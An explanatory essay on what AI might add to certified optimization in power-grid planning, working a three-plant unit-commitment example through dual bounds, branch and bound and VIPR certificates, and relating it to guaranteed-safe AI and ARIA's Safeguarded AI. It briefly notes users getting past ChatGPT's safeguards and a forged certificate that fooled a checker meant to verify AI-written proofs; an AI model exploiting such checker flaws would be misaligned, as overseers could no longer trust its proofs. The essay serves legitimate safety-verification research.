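# What AI adds beyond the certified optimization already used in operations research

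## What operations research certifies and what guaranteed-safe AI proposes

Operations research is the use of mathematics to decide how an organization should allocate limited resources. It grew out of military planning in the Second World War, and planners now use it to schedule power stations, assign aircraft and crews, and move goods through supply chains. Its central tool is the mathematical program. A planner writes down the quantities to choose (the variables), the conditions they must satisfy (the constraints) and a number to minimize or maximize (the objective). Software called a solver then looks for the best choice. For many of these programs, the solver can also prove that no better choice exists, or that any better choice would improve the objective by only a small percentage.

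Guaranteed-safe AI is a 2024 research proposal for AI systems that come with proofs about their behaviour. Its backers name power grids and supply chains among the early applications, and those industries already use mathematical optimization for planning. A planning problem small enough to solve by hand can help show what AI would add there.

### Scheduling three power plants

A grid operator has to supply 150 megawatts (MW) for one hour. It has three plants, all of them off.

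| Plant | Maximum output | Running cost | Start cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 MW | £20/MWh | £1,000 |
| B | 80 MW | £40/MWh | £800 |
| C | 60 MW | £45/MWh | £300 |

The start cost falls due once, however much the plant then produces. A running plant can produce anything from zero up to its maximum. This is a tiny case of unit commitment, the problem of deciding which power plants to switch on, and when, to meet demand at least cost. Write a, b and c for the three outputs in MW, and u, v and w for three switches, each equal to 1 if its plant is on and 0 if it is off. The program is then:

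> minimize 20a + 40b + 45c + 1,000u + 800v + 300w
>
> subject to a + b + c = 150
>
> 0 ≤ a ≤ 100u, 0 ≤ b ≤ 80v, 0 ≤ c ≤ 60w
>
> u, v and w each 0 or 1

The third line caps plant A's output at 100 MW when u = 1 and forces it to zero when u = 0, so no plan can use power from A without including the cost of starting it.

This is a mixed-integer program (MIP) because some of its variables must be whole numbers and others need not be. The on/off variables make it hard to solve. According to *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026), these variables make unit commitment non-convex, meaning that a mixture of two valid plans need not be valid. For example, the midpoint between a plan that runs B and a plan that runs C has both plants half started, which no operator can do.

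Three switches allow eight combinations. Five of them fall short of 150 MW: everything off, any plant alone, and B with C, which together reach only 140 MW. The other three can meet demand.

| Plants on | Cheapest outputs | Running cost | Start costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A 100, C 50 | £4,250 | £1,300 | £5,550 |
| A and B | A 100, B 50 | £4,000 | £1,800 | £5,800 |
| A, B and C | A 100, B 50, C 0 | £4,000 | £2,100 | £6,100 |

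A plan is feasible if it satisfies every constraint, and optimal if no feasible plan costs less. Each row of the table shows the cheapest of many feasible plans that turn on the same plants. With A and C on, for instance, A could drop to 90 MW and C rise to 60 MW, but every megawatt-hour moved from A to C adds £25. The optimal plan runs A at 100 MW and C at 50 MW for £5,550. The obvious rule of turning on plants in order of running cost would miss this plan, because it would pick B before C. B costs £5 less than C per megawatt-hour but £500 more to start, so it would need to produce 100 MWh to make up the difference, and it can produce at most 80 MWh in one hour.

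Real schedules are much larger. Each extra plant doubles the number of combinations for a single hour, and a hundred plants over 24 hours have 2 to the power 2,400 on/off patterns, about a 1 followed by 722 zeros. If starting a plant cost nothing, the operator could schedule each hour separately. The formulation in *A New Hybrid Quantum-Classical Algorithm for Solving the Unit Commitment Problem* (2025) leaves out start costs and splits into hourly problems, each with one switch and one output per plant, as here. The formulation in *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (2025) ties the hours together by including start-up and shut-down costs and minimum times for a plant to stay on or off. Operators also have to meet reserve requirements and stay within transmission line limits. According to *A Polyhedral Study on Unit Commitment* (2026), they often have to solve the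 whole problem several times a day.

There are too many patterns to check one at a time, so a solver keeps the best plan it has found and also computes a dual bound, a proved limit that no feasible plan can beat (the next section shows how). The difference between the plan's cost and the bound is the optimality gap. If the operator held the £5,800 plan and the dual bound stood at £5,500, the gap would be £300, or about 5 per cent, and the operator would know that further searching could save at most that much.

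The solver's answer therefore contains two claims, that the plan is feasible and that it is optimal. Anyone can check feasibility by putting the six numbers into the constraints. Optimality is much harder to check because it is a claim about every plan the solver did not choose. It requires a certificate, which is data that comes with an answer and lets a simple, independent program check a claim about it. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2017) designed a certificate format for MIPs in *Verifying Integer Programming Results* because solvers occasionally return wrong results and most do not make the record of their search readily available.

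### What guaranteed-safe AI asks for

Developers usually check an AI system before release by testing it and having skilled people try to make it misbehave. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that this can find failures but cannot show that none remain. It cites ChatGPT, which went through months of evaluation before release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. It argues that AI should follow the path of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

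Their proposal has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and it answers questions about what would happen if the AI took a given action. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier proves, or puts a bound on, how far the AI system meets the specification in the world model. A guaranteed-safe AI system is one with a quantitative safety guarantee that these components produce together, under three criteria:

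- **Societal risk.** The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
- **Guarantee.** The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model. A proof certificate qualifies, and so does a bound on a probability.
- **Coverage.** The world model includes all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it errs on the side of caution.

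The guarantee holds only "with respect to the world model". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise says that formal verification, the strictest form of guarantee, is complete only "given specified assumptions". It adds that, as of mid-2025, such techniques could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier AI systems.

An appendix to the 2024 paper states the definition formally. A policy π assigns a probability to each action after every history of observations. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Using a set lets the model represent both chance and uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A specification ψ assigns each policy and world model pair a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the result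 falls in a permissible range.

Dalrymple and colleagues also grade each component on a scale by how much safety it would give if it worked. These are the levels that matter for planning problems:

| Component | Scale | Relevant levels |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–5 | 2: a machine-learned model, tested against models that people made<br>3: a model that human experts have fully audited<br>4: a model with a formal proof that it is a sound simplification of physical laws |
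| Safety specification | 0–7 | 3: hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize<br>5: AI-written in parts, with every part audited by people<br>6: hand-written and comprehensive |
| Verifier | 0–10 | 7: a targeted search for failures that would cover every case given unlimited time<br>8: the same, with a known measure of what a finite search has left uncovered<br>9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including formal proof<br>10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

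Strong guarantees, in their view, need a verifier at level 8 or above.

### The two side by side

The three-plant schedule fits this definition. The policy always orders plant A to run at 100 MW and plant C at 50 MW. In the world model, demand is exactly 150 MW and each plant delivers exactly the power ordered. The specification equals 1 if all the constraints hold and 0 otherwise. The verifier adds 100 and 50, compares each output with its maximum, and returns 1.

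On the scales, the specification belongs at level 3, since a person wrote it by hand and it covers one narrow property. The verifier reaches level 9, and level 10 for a problem this small. The world model is harder to place because Dalrymple and colleagues put models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5, but their description of level 4 requires a formal link to physical law. Nobody has derived "80 MW at £40" from physics, so level 3, an expert-audited model, is the safer reading.

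The check would add the same thing if a language model, rather than a solver, had proposed the schedule. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how the AI system was made and whether anyone can interpret it, as long as the verifier can check the system or its output.

The hardest thing for the solver to prove, that no cheaper plan exists, is not a safety property. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that the system can satisfy completely, so that there is no pressure to keep optimizing. "As cheap as possible" has no such stopping point unless the operator turns it into a threshold, such as a cost within 1 per cent of the dual bound.

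Of the three criteria, the schedule fully meets only the one about a guarantee, and it partly meets the one about societal risk. The requirement to supply 150 MW reflects something society wants, and a real operator's reserve requirement reflects a judgement about how much blackout risk is tolerable. But that judgement enters the program only as a fixed number of megawatts. The constraints include neither the probability of a blackout nor the level of risk that people agreed to.

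Coverage is also partial. If plant A breaks down during the hour, the optimal plan is left with C's 60 MW, and even the £6,100 plan, which runs all three plants, could supply only 140 MW. No schedule for these three plants can meet demand without A, but the certificate for the £5,550 plan is still valid because the model does not include breakdowns. The coverage criterion applies only to effects relevant to the specification, so a narrow specification makes coverage easier to claim. For example, a specification about meeting demand makes breakdowns and forecast errors relevant, but not air pollution.

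The certificate covers one plan for one situation, whereas guaranteed-safe AI aims for guarantees that cover a policy in every situation the world model allows. The criteria do not include this difference. At a demand of 165 MW, for example, the same order fails because A and C can supply only 160 MW between them, and the operator has to solve the program again.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds a research programme on guaranteed-safe AI, knows how close this field is to operations research. Its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) lists eight kinds of certificate that could support a safety guarantee, including the "branch-and-bound certificate", for which it cites the paper by Cheung and colleagues. Branch and bound is the method by which MIP solvers split a problem into cases and rule them out.

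A safety programme would want such a certificate because a dual bound applies to all feasible plans at once, showing that none costs less than the bound. ARIA wants to prove properties of the same form, for example that the probability of a bad outcome stays within stated limits under every condition in a given set. The method that rules out cheaper schedules can, in principle, rule out dangerous conditions. Dalrymple's 2024 revision of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, sets the programme's target at verifier levels 7 to 9, which puts an integer-programming certificate at the top of the range. The thesis as it stood in May 2026 (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*) keeps branch and bound on the list.

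Dalrymple and colleagues trace the three-part design to a problem-solving program from 1961 and do not claim it as new. They describe automated planners, which derive plans from a formal model, as "self-verifying" AI systems. Their survey of related work has entries on planning and safety engineering, but none on operations research.

In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that generative AI lacks what operations research has spent decades developing, such as explicit constraints and planning for the worst case. They point out that a prompt telling a model to respect a capacity limit does not enforce the limit, and that once an external checker enforces it, the AI is only making proposals. That is close to ARIA's design, in which an AI system searches for proofs and a small trusted program checks them. The two camps largely agree on the architecture, but how much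 the AI contributes to it remains an open question.

### Four things AI might add

The proposals contain four candidates.

AI could build the model. In the three-plant problem, someone had to decide to include switches and a start cost but leave out breakdowns. Making such decisions for a national grid takes specialists a long time. Dalrymple wants AI systems to help experts write world models and even to conjecture them from data, which are levels 2 to 4 on the world-model scale. The danger is that a proof is only as reliable as the model it uses. If plant A can really produce only 85 MW, the £5,550 plan leaves the grid 15 MW short even though its certificate passes every check.

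The second candidate for what AI adds is richer specifications. ARIA's sample specification requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that someone comes to harm under the AI controller who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. Ammann also wants specifications in probabilistic temporal logic, a formal language for claims about the probability and order of events. The three-plant program contains no such specifications, but constraints in operations research can include probabilities and sequences, so AI may add less than this contrast suggests.

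A solver also needs numbers in fixed places, but much of what an operator knows comes in other forms. ARIA's thesis proposes AI that extracts physical parameters from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and images of charts. This contribution, the use of unstructured inputs, changes where the 150, the 80 and the £800 come from but not the structure of the program. An error in an extracted value does the same damage as an error in the model, and the solver cannot detect it.

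The last candidate is scale or speed. ARIA looks for applications with problems ranging from almost trivial, through "routine for baseline methods", to a size that would be a "game-changer" if it became practical to solve. Unit commitment fits well, since large cases remain hard and operators have little time to solve them. But ARIA's stated aim is a learned controller that outperforms "non-certified baselines", and in unit commitment the method to beat already produces a dual bound. If an AI system finds the £5,550 plan in a tenth of the time but gives no bound, the operator knows less about the plan than they would have with the solver. If it also produces the bound in a tenth of the time, the operator gains speed without losing that information.

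## How a solver proves that a plan is optimal

The usual way to prove that no plan for the three plants costs less than £5,550 starts by putting a price on power.

### A bound from a price

Suppose the operator pays every plant £50 per MWh. Plant A then makes £30 per MWh over its running cost, or £3,000 at full output, which leaves £2,000 after its start cost. Plant B makes £10 per MWh over its running cost, or £800 at full output, and plant C makes £5 per MWh, or £300. For both B and C, these amounts exactly equal the start cost. At this price, no plan can give A more than £2,000 of profit, or give B or C any profit.

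The cost of a plan is the operator's payments minus the plants' profits. The operator pays 150 × £50 = £7,500 under every feasible plan, and the plants keep at most £2,000 as profit, so no feasible plan costs less than £5,500. This lower limit is called a dual bound. The best plan costs £5,550, which leaves a gap of £50, or 0.9 per cent.

The reasoning gives a valid bound at any price, but £50 gives the highest one. The bound is £5,000 at £40 and £4,600 at £60. Changing the price can't close the gap, so the solver needs another method.

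### Multipliers as a certificate

The price argument amounts to multiplying the constraints by fixed numbers and adding them up:

> 50 × (a + b + c = 150)
>
> 30 × (100u − a ≥ 0)
>
> 10 × (80v − b ≥ 0)
>
> 5 × (60w − c ≥ 0)
>
> 2,000 × (−u ≥ −1)

The sum is 20a + 40b + 45c + 1,000u + 800v + 300w ≥ 5,500. The left side is the plan's cost, so this is the same bound. The multipliers are the price, the three plants' margins per MWh and A's profit. Anyone with those five numbers can check the bound with a pocket calculator.

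The proof uses the fact that u is at most 1, but it never uses the fact that a switch must be 0 or 1. It therefore also covers plans with fractional switches, such as one that runs A fully, starts five-sixths of C and costs exactly £5,500. Dropping the whole-number requirement turns a MIP into a linear program, called its LP relaxation, which is much easier to solve.

Every linear program has bounds of this kind. Write it as: minimize q·x subject to Mx ≥ r and x ≥ 0, where x lists the variables, q their costs, and M and r the constraints. Its dual is a second linear program with one multiplier per constraint, collected in y:

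> maximize r·y subject to Mᵀy ≤ q and y ≥ 0

For any feasible x and y, q·x ≥ (Mᵀy)·x = y·(Mx) ≥ r·y. The first inequality holds because x is nonnegative, and the second because y is nonnegative. Any feasible y therefore gives a lower bound on the cost. By the duality theorem, if the original program has an optimal solution, the best y gives a bound equal to that solution's cost.

Multipliers can also prove that no solution exists. If some y ≥ 0 satisfies Mᵀy ≤ 0 and r·y > 0, then a feasible x would imply the contradiction 0 ≥ r·y > 0. Such a y is called a Farkas proof, after Gyula Farkas, and every infeasible linear program has one. For example, with plant A off, adding the demand constraint to the limits on the plants gives 0 ≥ 10, because B and C together fall 10 MW short of demand.

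A linear program always has a certificate of optimality with about one number per constraint. But Cheung and colleagues point out that a short certificate may not exist for a mixed-integer program.

### Branch and bound

Since no single price closes the £50 gap, the solver uses branch and bound, with a separate proof for each case. Four cases, the leaves of the search tree, are enough here:

| Leaf | Lowest cost | Why |
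|---|---|---|
| A off | No feasible plan | B and C supply at most 140 MW |
| A and C on | £5,550 | A price of £45 |
| A on, B and C off | No feasible plan | A supplies at most 100 MW |
| A and B on, C off | £5,800 | A price of £40 |

In the leaf with A and C on, the operator has to pay C's £300 start cost whatever happens, so a price of £45 is enough to make C run. At that price, A makes a profit of £1,500, B cannot cover its start cost, and C loses £300. The bound is £6,750 − £1,500 + £300 = £5,550, which equals the plan's cost. The four leaves cover every combination of switches and none contains a cheaper plan, so the £5,550 plan is optimal.

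The solver can stop splitting a branch before it has fixed every switch. It leaves B undecided in the leaf with A and C on, because the relaxation's solution there already has B off. Once the solver has a plan for £5,550, it can also discard any branch with a bound of £5,550 or more. With A on and C off, the relaxation costs only £5,500 because it can start five-eighths of B, so the solver has to split that case again.

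Most solvers also strengthen the relaxation with cutting planes, extra constraints that remove fractional plans but keep all the whole-number ones. For example, adding up the demand and capacity constraints gives 100u + 80v + 60w ≥ 150. Raising the 80 and the 60 to 100 keeps this true, and dividing by 100 gives u + v + w ≥ 1.5. The switches are whole numbers, so their sum must be at least 2, which means at least two plants have to run.

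### Rounding errors and bugs

In exact arithmetic, branch and bound fully proves that a plan is optimal. But nearly all MIP solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest, so they have to tolerate small constraint violations. SCIP, a widely used open-source solver, accepts a violation of less than a millionth of the constraint's size. For a demand of 150 MW, this permits a shortfall of up to 150 watts. *MIP-DD* (Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner, 2024) gives the exact rule.

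Solvers also stop before the gap reaches zero. Commercial solvers have default gaps between 0.01 and 0.0001 per cent (Hoen and Gleixner, 2024, *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*). For the £5,550 plan, "optimal" would then mean within 56 pence of the best possible value at the largest of these gaps, and within about half a penny at the smallest.

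Neither tolerance would trouble a grid operator. A more serious worry is that rounding leads the solver to close a leaf that contains a better plan. Hoen and Gleixner tested this by running SCIP as a plain branch-and-bound solver, without cutting planes, and rechecking every closed leaf in a way that rounding cannot affect. They used 57 problems that SCIP finds easy and 50 that others had selected for numerical difficulty, with three hours for each. They looked for four kinds of error:

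- **Solution error.** SCIP accepted a plan that cannot satisfy the constraints exactly unless its whole-number choices change.
- **Bound error.** SCIP discarded a branch as too expensive, but the exact bound was below the cost of its best plan so far.
- **Gap error.** The plan at a leaf was feasible but cost more than the exact bound, so a cheaper one could remain.
- **Infeasibility error.** SCIP ruled out a branch as infeasible although its relaxation had a solution.

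Some bound and gap errors are harmless because SCIP later finds a better plan that would have justified closing the leaf anyway. The counts below include these harmless errors.

| | Easy problems | Difficult problems |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, every decision correct | 49 | 11 |
| Finished, at least one wrong decision | 2 | 20 |
| Ran out of time, every decision correct | 6 | 14 |
| Ran out of time, at least one wrong decision | 0 | 5 |
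| Leaves checked | 19,952,937 | 8,389,838 |
| Share of leaves with an error | 0.0002% | 0.0054% |

Reordering the variables and constraints changed these results only slightly. On the easy problems, about one leaf in 500,000 was wrong, and only two problems were affected. One had 39 wrong leaves out of 688,018 but still ended with the right answer. The other's answer was off in the eighth decimal place.

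On the difficult problems, a few wrong leaves could ruin the result. In one case, SCIP wrongly closed one leaf out of 7,414 and reported that the problem had no solution, when the true optimum was 200. In another, four wrong leaves out of 31,081 led to a reported optimum of about 11,209, a tenth of the true value of 113,091. The low error rate is therefore less reassuring than it looks, especially for guaranteed-safe AI. If a solver were used to look for dangerous conditions rather than cheaper schedules, the first error would amount to a false proof that no danger exists.

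Hoen and Gleixner also tightened SCIP's tolerance from a millionth to a billionth. That removed many of the solution errors, but SCIP had to explore more branches, and on one problem they could no longer verify a result they had verified before.

Most leaves could be confirmed without slow exact calculations, 94 per cent in the easy set and 99.7 per cent in the difficult one. This is possible because every price gives a valid bound, so an error in the price can weaken the bound but not invalidate it. If rounding turns £50 into £49.99, the bound falls to £5,499.50. Only the final sum needs care, and rounding it in the safe direction is enough.

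Besides rounding, bugs in a solver's code can cause wrong answers. SCIP grew from about 704,000 lines of code in version 3.1 to more than a million in version 9.1, and Hoen and colleagues count 51 documented fixes to MIP-related bugs across a few releases. In one case, a coding mistake made SCIP compute 153,600 for a quantity whose true value was 313,600, and the bug stayed in the backlog for more than three years.

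Commercial and exact solvers make mistakes too. Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach*, used several solvers as components of a larger algorithm and had it log a proof of its results. The logging exposed nine false claims of optimality by Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on four of their 1,786 test problems, and four wrong results from an older exact version of SCIP. Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors but not programming errors, so there is still reason to have a separate program check the answer.

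### A certificate for the three plants

Cheung and colleagues named their certificate format VIPR, after the title of their paper. Each line of a VIPR certificate is a statement with a reason that refers only to the problem and to earlier lines. A line can introduce an assumption, combine earlier constraints using multipliers, round a constraint as in the cutting-plane example, or use the cost of a known plan as a limit. It can also "unsplit" two cases, so that a statement true in both no longer depends on either assumption. A checker needs only these rules and no knowledge of how solvers work.

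For the three plants, the proof that no plan costs less than £5,550 takes nine lines:

| Line | Statement | Reason | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C is on | Assumption | 1 |
| 2 | Cost ≥ 5,550 | Combination (price £45) | 1 |
| 3 | C is off | Assumption | 3 |
| 4 | B is off | Assumption | 4 |
| 5 | 0 ≥ 50 | Combination | 3, 4 |
| 6 | B is on | Assumption | 6 |
| 7 | Cost ≥ 5,800 | Combination (price £40) | 6 |
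| 8 | Cost ≥ 5,800 | Unsplit 5 and 7 | 3 |
| 9 | Cost ≥ 5,550 | Unsplit 2 and 8 | None |

Line 5 is a contradiction because A alone leaves the grid 50 MW short. B must therefore be on if C is off. The last line depends on no assumptions, so it holds for every plan. The split on plant A has disappeared because no other step depended on it.

Real certificates contain a lot of such unnecessary material. Cheung and colleagues wrote a tool that removes it, and in one extreme case it cut a certificate from 10 GB to 8 kB. On the 39 easy problems that exact SCIP solved both with and without certificates, printing them raised the average solving time from 23 to 48 seconds, partly because it ruled out some faster methods. Checking took 11.5 seconds, and the average certificate shrank from 77 to 34 MB.

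### What exact solving costs

Exact solving with certificates became part of SCIP's standard release in November 2025. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) describes a mode that uses no numerical tolerances and can write a VIPR certificate as it solves. The mode still does much of its calculation in floating point, with safe rounding, and switches to exact arithmetic where that fails.

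On a standard benchmark with a two-hour limit per run, ordinary floating-point SCIP finished 342 runs and the exact mode finished 161. On the runs that every version finished, the exact mode took 6.8 times as long. Part of the difference comes from features that the exact mode does not yet have, since ordinary SCIP finished only 235 runs with those features switched off. Hojny and colleagues put the slowdown at three to four times when both versions have the same features and around ten times against the default version. Either slowdown would matter to an operator who has to schedule a whole grid several times a day.

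Writing and checking the certificate takes extra time, though by their account no more than the solving itself. Logging the proof can add even less time when every variable is 0 or 1. For the median problem of this kind, Ihalainen and colleagues found that logging added 11 per cent to the solving time, but checking the proof took about six times as long as solving. Their format would not cover the three-plant problem as it stands, because the plants' outputs are not limited to 0 or 1.

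SCIP's certificate also does not cover presolving, the step in which a solver simplifies the problem before the search begins. On the three-plant problem, for instance, the solver could determine that demand cannot be met without A and fix u at 1. The VIPR format cannot yet express this step, so the certificate starts from the simplified problem. SCIP separately lets users check that the final plan is feasible in the original problem, but if presolving wrongly removed a cheaper plan, the certificate would not reveal it. The bug that remained in SCIP's backlog for three years was in a presolving routine. Presolving certificates do exist for problems with only 0/1 variables and whole-number data, but these again do not cover unit commitment.

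The largest recent example comes from pure mathematics. Chvátal's conjecture is about collections of sets that include every subset of each set in them. It says that one way to pick as many sets as possible from such a collection, with every two overlapping, is to take all the sets that contain one particular element. In *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory*, Looney, McDonald and colleagues (2026) used SCIP's exact mode to prove the conjecture for sets drawn from eight elements.

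An earlier exact run had solved this case without writing a certificate, which would have exceeded 1 TB and been too large to check. Looney and colleagues split the problem into 38 parts and got 38 certificates totalling 14 GB. Writing the certificates roughly doubled the computing time, from just over 5 hours to about 11.5. Checking them all took 33 minutes, about 5 per cent of the time it took to produce them. The split itself has no certificate and depends on theorems they proved by hand and a script that confirms no part is missing.

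### Who checks the checker

A checker is much smaller than a solver, but it can also be wrong. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, Wood, Zhou and colleagues (2023) forged a certificate that the standard VIPR checker accepted. The problem was to maximize x₁ + x₂ when each variable can be 0 or 1, so the correct answer is 2. The certificate gave a plan worth 1 and used it as proof that no plan is worth more than 1, but a known plan can only show that the best plan is worth at least that much.

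Wood and colleagues think it unlikely that an established solver would produce such a certificate. But in ARIA's design an AI system writes the proofs, so a checker for that purpose must handle such certificates correctly. Wood and colleagues wrote a precise definition of a valid certificate, translated it into a logical formula, and used verification software to prove that the formula is true exactly when the certificate is valid. Hojny and colleagues also point to a VIPR checker that has a machine-checked proof of correctness, written in the proof assistant HOL4. Newer formats do not always have such a proof, and the checker in *RPX* (2026), which certifies models that AI agents have rewritten, has none.

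People therefore use "certified" for at least three different things:

| Meaning | What the user gets | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A reported gap | A plan, a dual bound and the difference between them | The solver's arithmetic and all its code |
| An exactly checked proof | A certificate that passes a separate checker using exact arithmetic | The checker's code, and steps outside the certificate such as presolving |
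| A proof checked by verified software | A certificate that passes a checker with its own proof of correctness | The tools behind that proof, and steps outside the certificate |

Papers do not always make clear how strictly a result was checked. Looney and colleagues describe their result as formally verified, but they used the official VIPR checker, so the proof was checked exactly, not formally verified. The type of checking matters for guaranteed-safe AI because Dalrymple and colleagues reserve verifier level 9 for sound bounds. A gap reported by a floating-point solver is strong evidence but does not meet that standard.

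Commercial solvers also report a gap for MIPs. Hojny and colleagues write that virtually all available MIP solvers use floating-point arithmetic and that such solvers cannot, by design, produce certificates that others can verify. A customer who doubts that a plan is optimal can run a second solver and compare the results. Agreement is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that both solvers discarded a better plan.

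Hoen and Gleixner note that most industrial users can live with a plan that is slightly suboptimal or slightly infeasible, so they have had little reason to demand certainty. That demand comes from areas such as chip verification, combinatorial auctions and mathematical proofs. Developers of SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be true, face stricter rules. According to *The Refutation Gap* (2026), the main track of their annual competition has required proof logging for about a decade.

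Hoen and Gleixner suggest a method that may provide proofs without giving up fast solvers. A floating-point solver does the search, and the method then certifies the leaves of the search tree that were closed correctly and sends only the few wrong ones to an exact solver. Their results make this plausible, since wrong leaves were so rare. But the method needs access to the solver's leaves, and it does not yet handle presolving or cutting planes, which give commercial solvers much of their speed.

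## How much of power and logistics practice is certified

The operators of American electricity markets compute a dual bound every day when they decide which power stations to run. In much of the rest of power and logistics, planners rely on approximations, search methods that give no bound, or their own judgement.

### One day in an American electricity market

PJM runs the grid and the wholesale market across all or part of thirteen states, mostly in the east. Demand there reached 160.2 gigawatts on 23 June 2025, about a thousand times the demand in the three-plant problem (Regev, Tsybina and Peleš, 2026, *Fast Relax-and-Round Unit Commitment with Sub-hourly Mechanical and Ramp Constraints*). The day before delivery, plant owners submit offers and PJM solves unit commitment as a MIP. *GO Competition Challenge 3* (Holzer, Elbert and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,000 generators over 24 or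 48 time intervals as a fairly difficult but reasonable size. A problem that size has 24,000 or 48,000 on/off decisions.

The operator has a few hours to clear the day-ahead market. MISO, which runs the market in much of the Midwest and part of the South, allowed six hours in 2005 and had cut that to four by 2009. Gisin, Gu and David (2017) reported in *Factors Impacting Large-scale Security Constrained Unit Commitment Performance and Day-Ahead Market Software* that operators took two to three hours to post results and often needed several reruns. The speed of the software sometimes influenced the design of the market.

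Operators therefore stop at a small gap instead of waiting for a full proof. Slides published by the US energy regulator FERC (2020) report results for the research solver HIPPO on MISO's day-ahead problems, where it stopped once the gap fell to 0.1 per cent or $24,000. On the three-plant problem, 0.1 per cent is £5.55, so the £5,500 bound from a single price would be too loose and the solver would have to branch.

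A standard MIP solver took 18 to 41 minutes on five normal cases. On five hard ones it took 3.4 to 17.5 hours, and only one would have fitted into a four-hour window. HIPPO finished all ten in under half an hour. It first solved a coarser hourly model to a 1 per cent optimality gap, then improved that plan at 15-minute resolution.

PJM moved to MIP in the mid-2000s and estimated that the change saved around $100 million a year. Its earlier method, Lagrangian relaxation, uses prices, as the £5,500 bound does, and leaves the same kind of gap. MISO has reported savings of $2.1 billion to $3 billion for 2007 to 2010, but that figure covers the benefits of its whole market, not just the solver.

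Some researchers would give up the bound for speed. Regev and colleagues expect the number of generating units to grow, perhaps tenfold, as plants get smaller. Their method lets the on/off variables take fractional values, ranks the plants by those values and tries switching on more and more of them in that order. On a laptop, it was thousands of times faster than an open-source MIP solver. Its plans cost less than 6 per cent more on small problems and about the same on the largest problem compared, which had 270 units. But the open-source solver needed about ten hours for that problem, so it is a weak stand-in for the software that market operators use.

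For the three plants, the relaxation can reach £5,500 by starting part of C or part of B. Rounding C up gives the optimal £5,550 plan, and rounding B up gives the £5,800 plan. A method that only rounds provides no way to tell whether its plan is the optimal one.

The day-ahead schedule is not final either. According to a document filed with the Missouri Public Service Commission, MISO can commit additional plants before the day-ahead market clears, after it posts the results and at any time during the day itself. It uses an optimizer for this too, but each proof of optimality covers only one run, with earlier decisions fixed. Suppose the operator has started A and C for 150 MW and demand turns out to be 165 MW. The cheapest remedy is to start B as well, for a total of £6,700. If the operator had known the demand in advance, it could have met it with A and B alone for £6,400, so the two decisions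 together cost £300 more than necessary, even though each was optimal when the operator made it.

The real-time problem is easier to certify. Most on/off decisions are already fixed, so every five minutes the operator solves a linear program for plant outputs only, and a linear program always has a short certificate of optimality. MISO also reruns a look-ahead commitment for the next three hours every 15 minutes, mainly to decide which quick-starting plants to turn on.

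Operators can still order a plant on or off by hand when the software has missed something. Engineers also build their judgement into the model beforehand. Holzer and colleagues describe special constraints that force certain generators to run in well-studied situations, and deliberately cautious limits on transmission lines. The solver treats these as fixed, and its proof does not cover whether they are right. They exist largely because the model leaves out part of the physics.

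### A proved plan that the grid cannot carry

In the three-plant program, power has no location. Suppose instead that A and C stand at one end of a transmission line, and that B and the city with its 150 MW of demand are at the other. Measure power in units of 100 MW and voltage as a fraction of its normal level. Let V₁ be the voltage at the plants' end, V₂ the voltage in the city, δ the angle by which the second lags behind the first, and x the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. For a line without resistance, the power P and the reactive power Q that reach the city are:

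> P = V₁V₂ sin δ / x
>
> Q = (V₁V₂ cos δ − V₂²) / x

Reactive power flows back and forth in each cycle and does no net work, but the grid needs it to hold up the voltage. The alternating-current (AC) equations for real and reactive power are nonlinear, so a linear MIP cannot include them. Planners instead use the "DC" approximation, which sets both voltages to 1, replaces sin δ with δ and drops the reactive power equation. That leaves P = δ / x, which is linear.

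The £5,550 plan sends all 150 MW across the line, so P = 1.5. If x = 0.3, the DC model gives an angle of 0.45 radians, and the plan is feasible in that model as long as the line is rated for 150 MW. In the AC equations, with V₁ held at 1 and no source or use of reactive power in the city (Q = 0), V₂ = cos δ and P = sin 2δ / (2x). Then sin 2δ = 0.9 and the city voltage is about 0.85, far outside a typical limit of 5 per cent either side of normal. If x = 0.35, sin 2δ would have to be 1.05, which no angle satisfies, so the line could not deliver the power at all, yet the plan would still be feasible in the DC model.

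Running A and B solves the problem, because the line then carries only 100 MW and B can supply reactive power in the city to keep the voltage at 1. The certificate for the £5,550 plan is still correct, but the cheapest plan that this grid can carry is this one, which costs £5,800.

Holzer and colleagues explain that short-term planning does not usually model AC power flow, so operators rely on automatic controls to correct the voltages once a plan is running. If those controls reach their limits, equipment can be damaged and failures can cascade. In the past, fixed equipment and advance studies of difficult situations kept this risk low, but Holzer and colleagues expect that approach to become impractical because wind and solar power produce a much wider variety of operating conditions.

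The DC model also ignores the power lost as heat in the lines, so a plan that generates exactly 150 MW will always deliver slightly less. *Alternating Methods for Large-Scale AC Optimal Power Flow with Unit Commitment* (2025) cites Baker's 2021 paper *Solutions of DC OPF are never AC feasible* (OPF is optimal power flow). The DC model is also a weak approximation, since Dada (2026) found that a simple linear model fitted to data can outperform it.

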